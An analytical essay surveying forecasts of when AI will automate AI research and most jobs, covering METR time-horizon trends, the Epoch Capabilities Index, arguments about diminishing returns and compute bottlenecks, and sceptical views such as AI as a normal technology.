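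In October 2026, Todd concluded that all four drivers had kept working and that he had been too cautious. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the faster trend and the older one. AI stayed on the faster trend. He still expects the limits to slow progress around 2030, but AI has already advanced further than he expected, which should make AGI by then more likely. Earlier in 2026, he thought that something like AGI would probably arrive in three to four years if trends merely continued, and that an acceleration could bring it in one to two.

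Others give similar dates, though not always for Todd's reasons. In autumn 2024, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke of AGI in "as soon as 10 years". 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying in June 2026, "We're only a few years out now." In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simple model that predicts 99 percent automation of AI research and development in about 2032. He published it nine months before METR's report on Anthropic led other forecasters to bring their dates forward.

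### Dwarkesh Patel's change of view

Dwarkesh Patel used to hold a version of the same view. In a Limitless podcast interview titled *Dwarkesh Patel*, he said that by 2028, or 2030 at the latest, companies would run out of the energy needed to sustain fourfold yearly growth. Limitless summarised his forecast as a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2040.

He also thought that AI lacked continual learning, which more compute might not supply. Continual learning means picking up a job by doing it, as a new employee does, and keeping what one has learned. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, called it "a huge bottleneck". He expected AI's value to jump once it could do this, because all the copies of a model could pool what each had learned in a different job.

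In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that AI companies were paying for training environments to teach models one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He thought this would be pointless if they were close to an AI that could learn as people do. In early 2026 he would still have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away.

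By November he expected it by 2030. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, forecasts AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He then expects AI to at least match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He bases this partly on METR's report on Anthropic, but also gives a lot of weight to progress in mathematics. In 2024 AI could solve almost no problems from a high-school competition, and two years later it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

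Patel thinks AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians mostly want to understand things, so a long list of solved problems has limited value to them unless it leads to new theory. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and it can find out by trying. Much of the work is patiently testing combinations of known ideas. Patel gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers published it in 2017, but his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that somebody could have invented it two years earlier.

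Patel (2026) still doesn't think AI can learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says that AI is less productive because it lacks basic learning abilities, and remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. However, he now expects automated researchers to find whatever is missing. He imagines them making as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

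Cindy Wu objects that researchers must first turn a vague goal into something they can measure, and that this is most of the work. Patel answers that good measures of general ability already exist, including how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. That answer is reasonable for fast learning but less convincing for learning a job, where testing whether an AI has improved over six months may take six months. Mathematics is of little use as a guide here, because a proof checker returns a result almost immediately.

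### If AI takes over the research first

Patel's new position is also the main objection to the idea that progress must slow around 2030. If AI automates AI research in 2027 or 2028, faster discovery could replace growth in chips and staff as the source of progress before that growth reaches its limits.

A rough calculation suggests that AI may already contribute enough to offset a slowdown in compute growth. Fourfold annual growth in training compute is 2 doublings a year, and threefold annual gains in algorithms add about 1.6, for a total of 3.6. Todd thinks limits on chip-making could cut compute growth to about 50 percent a year from 2029, or 0.6 doublings, so AI would have to add 1.4 doublings a year to keep the total at 3.6. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues infer for Anthropic, and the whole speedup comes from better algorithms, AI is already adding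 about 2.5 doublings a year (0.7 × 3.6). Progress would still slow from its present pace, but it would not fall below the pace before AI began to help.

The reply is that AI couldn't contribute as much with fewer new chips for experiments. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that even a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace. Tadepalli adds that growth in experimental compute probably helped cause the recent acceleration, even though METR found that faster growth in training compute was not a big part of it. If so, some of the speed-up credited to AI came from extra chips and would fade as chips became scarce.

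How much this reply matters depends on when AI automates research. Todd expects the compute available for training to at least triple every year until 2028, so AI that took over research in 2027 or 2028 would have a fast-growing supply of chips for its experiments. AI that took over in 2031 would start just as that growth slowed.

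## The view that broad automation is further off or cannot be dated from trends

Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation is the same kind of forecast as Kokotajlo's, but later. Other sceptics give no date, because they doubt that test scores and computing power determine when AI will be able to do most jobs, or when employers will let it. It can be unclear which kind of sceptic someone is. *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), by the economist John Quiggin, is subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". People have been saying for decades that fusion power is about 20 years away, so Quiggin was probably mocking such forecasts rather than predicting superhuman AI in 2046.

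Sceptics give three separate reasons for their view. Using AI to improve AI may bring diminishing returns, organisations may take decades to make use of AI that already works, and today's methods may lack an ability that most jobs require. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 weakened some versions of the claim that an ability is missing, but they have little bearing on how fast organisations change.

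### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, argued in September 2026 that AI won't make runaway progress even if it does all the research. He grants that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks and helps improve itself. But he estimates from the best current data that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

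He first notes that OpenAI's models needed human help on research tasks much shorter than their coding benchmark scores suggested they could manage. If such a gap stays the same size, it delays automation but doesn't prevent it. For example, if AI could handle research tasks only a sixteenth as long as the benchmarks imply, and that length doubled every four months, AI's performance on real research would be 16 months behind its benchmark results.

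OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens each (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, or about 7 percent more for each doubling of tokens. This comparison may make AI look less useful than it is, because a count of experiments ignores how well researchers chose them, and because experiments need chips regardless of how many tokens people use. Still, it suggests that growth in AI use is a poor measure of growth in research.

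Naam then argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, because ideas get harder to find and extra training and thinking time bring steeply diminishing returns. He also cites Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to *maintaining* the pace of progress. If so, part of AI's contribution is already in the trend, and a forecaster who extends the trend and then adds a speed-up from AI counts that part twice.

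Naam's argument rests partly on his seeing no sign of acceleration in September, but in November METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith (2026) summarises a version of the argument from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it requires more research spending than the last. Early dates remain possible while revenue and investment grow fast enough to cover these rising costs. The costs become a serious obstacle once spending levels off, which is also when Todd expects progress to slow.

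### How strong the loop has to be

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an exact condition for progress to keep accelerating. It is stated in terms of algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. With the amount of research labour fixed, a 1 percent rise in efficiency must increase the amount efficiency gains each year by more than 1 percent. If the increase is only half a percent, then after efficiency has risen fourfold, the yearly gain is twice as large but efficiency itself is four times as large, so its percentage growth rate has halved.

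Studies of past software and AI algorithms suggest that the condition does not hold without additional feedback loops. AI that does research creates such a loop, because better algorithms then also provide more research labour. The history of human-led research is therefore not enough to predict what happens after automation, but it does show how large a shortfall the extra labour would have to make up.

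Naam estimates that the whole loop has between a tenth and a fifth of the required strength. A 10 percent improvement in AI would then lead to roughly a further 1 or 2 percent, and that to a much smaller gain, for a total of about 11 to 12.5 percent. He calls the calibration tentative and asks for better data. The acceleration at Anthropic suggests that the calibration, which rests partly on OpenAI's earlier figures, may be too low. It doesn't refute the estimate, because AI could make research much faster once without each gain producing a larger one.

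Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the opposing case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), arguing that soon after AI can do AI research, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Naam replied in October 2026 with *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*. By then OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and press reports credited a swarm of 10,000 agents. Naam argued that extra agents speed up work but add much less ability to solve harder problems. He expects self-improvement to need conceptual breakthroughs before it can sustain itself, and doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make such breakthroughs repeatedly.

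The Navier–Stokes result makes speed and ability hard to separate. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about as much work as one agent would in a century. One agent can't in practice solve a problem that would take it a century, so enough speed does extend what AI can solve. Naam's argument holds if the important problems in AI research can't be solved this way, perhaps because each step depends on the result of the one before.

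Chips could also limit what a large number of automated researchers can do. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula from economics. With labour *L* and compute *K* weighted equally, the pace of software progress *Y* is:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how easily labour can replace compute, and the more negative it is, the harder that is to do. If compute is held at 1 and ρ is −0.2, ten times as much labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it about 10 times as fast. No amount of labour can make it more than 32 times as fast, or more than twice as fast if ρ is −1.

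A ceiling of 32 would do little to weaken the earliest forecasts, since it allows three decades of software progress in a year, but a ceiling of 2 would rule out an explosion from software alone. Nobody has run an AI laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips, so the value of ρ in those conditions is a guess. Better researchers might also design experiments that need less compute, which would raise the ceiling or remove it.

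### Delays that intelligence does not remove

Even in a strong feedback loop, each round takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that AI ability can grow towards infinity by a fixed date, as in the superexponential curve behind *AI 2027*, only if the time for each round shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose each round takes three months and successive rounds multiply ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. Ability rises about a thousandfold in a year and keeps growing faster, but never becomes infinite. This is a good objection to the steepest curves, but it gives little reason to expect TED-AI to arrive late, because TED-AI requires only a finite level of ability.

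Trial and error is slowest when it involves physical goods. George Hotz, whose company comma sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone, writes in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026) that a chip takes three months to make and a cheap shipment from China takes three weeks by boat. He also describes suppliers sending the wrong part and devices failing for no obvious reason. More intelligence would prevent some of these delays, but it wouldn't shorten the boat trip. These examples are a reason to expect slow growth in robots, factories and the supply of chips. They have less bearing on software that runs on existing chips, or on jobs done entirely on a computer.

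If Naam is right, progress will slow when growth in chips and spending slows, even at a company where AI does all the research. Forecasters who expect TED-AI soon after a SAR predict the opposite. Models that kept improving faster on a flat compute budget, or swarms that solved steadily harder problems as they grew, would be strong evidence against Naam's view. Naam admits he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

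Naam still expects progress to be incredibly rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology, so broad automation could arrive in the 2030s without an explosion. Smith, who is agnostic about the explosion, wrote in an introduction to Naam's essay that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not one happens in 2027.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor think that even very capable AI will change the economy gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which both transformed society, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

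They divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. In Narayanan's slides on the essay, large language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the innovation. Diffusion starts when individuals use such products to make simple apps, and continues as people change what they do to suit the technology. Benchmarks test the model, so they are weak evidence of whether a product is useful and even weaker evidence of whether a firm has reorganised itself around it.

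Reliability is one reason for the delay. If an AI handles 95 percent of insurance claims correctly, someone has to find the other 5 percent, which may mean checking every claim. Law is another reason, because a model may draft a contract as well as a solicitor does without changing who has to take responsibility for it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a February 2026 essay with Justin Curl that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper.

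They reject the idea of dating AGI, not just the early dates. In *at a glance*, a list of their main writings, they write in their summary of a 2025 essay that "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". For anyone who agrees, averaging 2028 with some later year isn't a sensible compromise, because there is no single event to date. The guide accordingly has a section on why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find.

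### The evidence from programming

Programming is the best test of this argument so far, because AI has advanced furthest there. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies and teams. He says these teams ship software moderately faster, with unclear benefit to users, and still need engineers, although people had expected output to increase enormously and engineers to become obsolete. The teams are also discovering problems, such as code that is hard to maintain and staff who burn out.

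That is good evidence that writing the code was only part of the job. It is weaker evidence about what will happen at AC, because firms that still depend on their engineers for design, checking and maintenance may not have reached that milestone.

Narayanan also worries that AI could make individual researchers more productive while slowing the field. By most measures, science as a whole has been slowing even as individual scientists produce more. If researchers all consult similar models, their ideas may become more alike. Companies can count experiments and code immediately but may not learn for years which ideas mattered, so they may reward the wrong work.

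The main reply is that an AI company is about the easiest place for AI to spread. Its staff understand the technology, it controls its own software, and it doesn't have to wait for a public release. METR's finding about Anthropic therefore doesn't show how quickly hospitals or insurers will change. It does address the question Narayanan had raised a few weeks before, whether automating tasks leads to faster progress. METR relied on Anthropic's own capability index, but that index is still much closer to a measure of progress than a count of experiments would be.

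Narayanan's position doesn't depend on AI being weak, so the autumn's mathematical results don't count against it. In August he and Kapoor reported two case studies in which AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, and he has described the agents as limited in creativity and judgement. In September he deliberately left these limits out of his argument, since AI companies might overcome them soon. He expects most cognitive jobs, like AI research, to still need people for the work between tasks, so that even automating every definable task would not cause a sudden break.

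Firms could prove Narayanan wrong by removing people from whole departments soon after AI learned the tasks, with no loss of quality. A laboratory that sped up after taking people out of its research process would be even stronger evidence. Narayanan wants to prevent this second outcome because he thinks the human bottleneck keeps people in control. He wants regulators to focus on closed loops in which AI improves itself. His prediction therefore depends partly on companies or governments choosing to keep people involved, and a company that fears losing to a faster rival may remove them.

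### The argument that an ability is missing

Some researchers think that scaling up today's methods will never produce general ability. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that a machine needs a world model, an internal simulation learned largely by observation that it can use to predict the results of possible actions and plan. He did not think larger language models would be enough.

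The claim that AI built on language models can't reason through long, difficult problems is no longer credible. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many considered the most famous open problem in mathematics. Volunteers who maintain the proof checker Lean verified the proof. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

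More cautious statements have also become outdated quickly. In March 2026 Lambert expected language models to master some new tasks that year besides programming and operating a computer through typed commands, but he thought it unclear which ones, and research mathematics turned out to be one of them.

A robot working in an unfamiliar kitchen might still need a world model in LeCun's sense, but it is less clear why an AI doing bookkeeping would. For remote work, the more relevant gap is continual learning, which Patel still considers missing although he has abandoned his late forecast. A new employee may be of little use in the first week but indispensable after six months, because they have learned what clients prefer and which mistakes matter. An AI whose underlying model doesn't change can keep notes, but Patel doubts that notes can replace this kind of learning.

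If continual learning is essential and AI still lacks it, AI should continue to set records in mathematics and programming while people keep most jobs that take months to learn. Forecasters who expect TED-AI by 2028 predict that this gap will close almost at once. It would count against the argument if an AI improved over several months in an ordinary office job as a good employee does, or if AI did such jobs well without learning in this way, for example by reading a firm's entire records before starting.

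Yudkowsky replies that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI. On this view, AI could take over AI research without the missing ability and then discover it, as Patel also expects. Slow tests of job performance and a lack of data from other fields could still hold AI back.

Sceptics now tend to make more limited claims. The philosopher Dan Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to them, writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that responsible sceptics don't confidently predict that deep learning is about to "hit a wall". He thinks their best arguments show, at most, that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and economic change more gradual than proponents expect. He considers none of these arguments decisive, so he thinks sceptics have to allow that the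 early forecasts might be right.

Anyone who still thinks a breakthrough is necessary has a principled reason not to extend a trend, because benchmark scores can rise every month without bringing an unknown idea any closer. With invented percentages as an example, if researchers have a 5 percent chance of finding the idea each year, the median wait is about 13 and a half years, however fast the scores rise. If automated researchers raised the yearly chance to 30 percent, the median wait would fall to about two years. Someone can therefore believe that an essential ability is missing and still expect AGI before 2030.

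## Whether trends in task length and benchmark scores can be extended

Forecasters who extend a trend most often choose METR's time horizon. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project considered it the best single piece of evidence about when coding will be automated, despite its flaws. To turn it into a date, forecasters have to choose a target task length and guess how long the doublings will continue. METR's data are much better evidence of the past pace than of the right target or how long the doublings will last.

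### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes 8 hours. The people averaged about five years of professional experience. On most of the longer tasks, they earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than the others.

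A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. METR's staff estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no successful times.

AI models then tried each task about eight times, with the same tools the people had, and a program scored the attempts. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results, giving its chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

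P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*. The model's 50 percent time horizon is *h*, because the formula gives a success probability of one half when *t* equals *h*. The parameter β sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which (t/h)^β equals a quarter.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes, so β is close to 1. According to the curve, the model should succeed on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks, 20 percent of four-hour tasks and 11 percent of eight-hour tasks. Across all the models, the 80 percent horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50 percent horizon.

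A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, though people often mistake it for the time an AI can work on its own. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A 50 percent horizon is the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success varies between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

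Many employers would want 99 percent reliability. With β at 1, the 99 percent horizon is 1/99 of the 50 percent horizon, or 36 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR doesn't publish this figure because measuring it would take many more very short tasks. Reading it off the fitted curve is also risky. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a set of mathematical puzzles and compares it with a curve on which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves rank the models similarly, but for a task ten times as long as the 50 percent horizon, METR's curve with β at 1 gives a 9 percent chance of success and the exponential curve gives 0.1 percent.

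### The record since 2019

The March 2025 paper found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 212 days (about seven months) since 2019, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80 percent horizon grew at nearly the same rate. Models released in 2024 suggested a doubling about every three months, but there were too few for a reliable estimate.

In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1, with 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as with the old tasks when the same recent models were included. But the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (107 to 161), and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR suspects that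 the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty, so the choice of tasks alone can change the measured pace by about a fifth.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
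| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Its interval is wide because Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in the test. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published a harder set of tasks on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

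Extending the trend since 2019 would have underestimated task length in 2026. In January of that year, Cotra calculated that the trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The best models reached roughly 40 hours by November.

An expected slowdown hasn't appeared either. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* includes a scenario in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026. But time horizons rose from 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 to a 40-hour week, or 2.9 doublings, in at most a year, so each doubling took about four months or less. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed between the two measurements, but they would have to have changed a great deal to hide a seven-month doubling time.

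### From 16 hours to a working month

A formula like the AI Futures Project's for uplift turns the trend into a date:

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

A person works about 167 hours in a month. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings, or about 13.5 months at four months each. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, so if its horizon was 16 hours, AI would reach a horizon of one working month in May 2027. By the same calculation, it would reach a 40-hour working week in September 2026, which fits the November result well.

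The table covers different targets, reliability levels and doubling times. For these calculations, the 80 percent horizon in April 2026 is assumed to have been 3.2 hours, a fifth of the 50 percent horizon.

| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50 percent | 3.4 | April 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| Working month, 80 percent | 5.7 | December 2027 | March 2028 | August 2029 |
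| Working year, 50 percent | 7.0 | May 2028 | August 2028 | April 2030 |
| Working year, 80 percent | 9.3 | January 2029 | May 2029 | September 2031 |

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected AI to be able to do tasks that take a person a month of work by some time between late 2028 and early 2031. Extending the newer trend gives dates at least a year and a half earlier.

An error in today's horizon matters less than an error in the pace. If the true horizon were a tenth of METR's figure, every date in the four-month column would slip by 13 months, but changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the date in the last row by more than two years. The uncertainty about today's horizon still matters, since the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range is 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at the recent rate.

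Nobody knows which row corresponds to an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo chose one year at 80 percent reliability, and his median date was mid-2028. That is about a year earlier than the plain exponential gives, partly because the AI Futures Model lets growth speed up. METR counts a task as long only if it is one piece of work in which each step depends on earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system where every repair exposes another fault. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Companies usually split a year's work among many people, so there may be few year-long tasks in this sense, and AI might automate most programming without being able to do one.

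### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI covers more kinds of test than the time horizon but has a less meaningful unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it. Any single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100 percent. The method therefore links many benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them.

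Suppose an old model scores 50 percent on an easy test and zero on a hard one, a newer model scores 95 and 10, and the newest scores 100 and 60. Neither test can measure the gaps between all three models, because the newest gets everything right on the easy test and the oldest gets everything wrong on the hard one. The middle model has a usable score on both, so its scores link the two tests.

The statistical model gives each AI a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. Leaving aside what a model could score by guessing, the expected score is:

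score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. In late 2025, Epoch AI did this for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. The result is only a scale of relative ability, like chess ratings. For the public index, Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

Progress on the ECI has been faster since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of this speed-up, and of others in METR's time horizon and a combined index of mathematics tests. The speed-ups began at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR has since reported that progress on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI sped up 1.9-fold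 from October 2025.

A fourth index, built from a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each puzzle and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't concentrated their training on this kind of work. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so they are good evidence about coding but much weaker evidence about office work.

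Also, as with most test scores, nobody can show that a gain from 140 to 150 points on the ECI is as large as one from 150 to 160. Stretching the upper part of the scale would keep every model in the same order but turn a straight trend line into an accelerating one. Statisticians have found a version of the same problem with hours of human work, although hours look like a firmer unit.

### What the statistical critiques found

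*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their model was better than METR's at predicting results it had not been fitted to.

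This could explain part of the fast growth after GPT-4, whose horizon of about four minutes lay inside the flat stretch. It can't explain the later growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed 30 minutes by February 2025. The horizon then grew from that model's one hour to Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in nine months, doubling about every 3.7 months. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but their finding leaves open the possibility of another flat or steep stretch among tasks that take weeks or months, where METR has little data.

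The human times are least reliable for those tasks. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such gaps matter in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A shared error in all the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

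ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the long tasks would have taken a typical professional longer than METR recorded, and AI's progress would have been faster than the published trend.

Another complaint was that METR tested models without the software that customers use with them. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes this complaint about Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming tools, and credits them with much of the improvement in AI coding during 2025. METR now lists both among the tools it chooses from when testing a model. The same critics also wanted many more tasks that take 16 hours to five days, and the November update added longer tasks.

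### Tasks without a clean answer

METR's original tasks come with complete instructions and a program that marks the result. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation was new or other people had to coordinate in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered AI's success rate by about 8 percentage points. Success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half, which suggests that messiness delays AI by a fixed amount. But the comparison covers only models from 2023 and 2024, and it includes no task as messy as ordinary research.

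How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the work. On a few real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR times people without this background, so a task it lists as 16 hours might take an insider one to three hours. The gap is probably smaller for month-long tasks, since a newcomer would learn most of the background in the first week or two.

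In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added work that calls for judgement. In one exercise, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers marked the designs. None of the designs was useful to METR's staff, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

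The test designs had improved, though. METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This progress can't be turned into a doubling time, because the ratings have no unit and researchers have to mark each design by hand. Forecasters therefore have no trend to extend for the part of research they most need to predict, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

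Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. He uses ECI scores to estimate how long a task each company's model should manage at 80 percent reliability. The estimates are 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months at the recent pace, but Naam thinks the gap is growing, because the task length OpenAI observed rose far more slowly between June and October than the estimates did.

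Four months is a short period for judging a trend, and Naam's benchmark figures are converted from the ECI rather than measured by METR. Redwood Research estimated only a twofold or threefold gap at 50 percent reliability, so the level of reliability may account for much of the disagreement. Naam's ratios imply that OpenAI's models reach 80 percent success on tasks of only about 12 minutes, yet its agents finish 46 percent of tasks that take two to four hours. Success falls much more slowly with length than it does in METR's tests, so many of the failures on short tasks must have another cause, such as vague instructions or missing information. Some requests may be impossible for anyone. If a tenth were, an AI would have to succeed at 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall.

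### Exponential, faster or levelling off

Most of the growth so far has come from AI getting better at recovering from mistakes, reasoning and using tools. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failed attempts, while OpenAI's later o1 did so in 2 of 32.

Some people conclude that task length should grow faster than exponentially. They argue, in Todd's summary, that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months, so each doubling would be easier than the last. A reader of Todd's article objected that people don't work this way. A junior developer who can deliver a major feature in a few weeks still can't plan and lead a million-line project, which takes knowledge that small projects don't teach. The objection is sound for people. AI may differ because it can train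 on records of many large projects, but nobody knows how much of a senior developer's knowledge those records contain.

METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. In a discussion of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a co-author said that a faster-than-exponential curve would have been too speculative, because nobody knew whether growth speeds up by 10 percent or 20 percent with each doubling. The higher rate would halve the time until the curve reaches infinity.

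In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight curves by fitting each one to the early data, checking how well it predicted the following six months, then adding the next result and repeating the test. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best overall. For the time horizon, that means exponential growth that changed pace once, when reasoning models arrived. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't rule them out.

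Whether doubling times shrink, stay constant or grow makes little difference to forecasts for near targets. Starting from 16 hours with a four-month doubling time, AI reaches tasks one working month long after 12 months if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, 13.5 if the pace is constant, and 15 if each takes 10 percent more. For tasks one working year long at 80 percent reliability, the level Kokotajlo chose for an Automated Coder, the same three assumptions about pace give 25, 37 and 57 months, or dates from May 2028 to January 2031. If data from the next year can't distinguish these assumptions, the forecasts for that level will therefore still differ by more than two and a half years.

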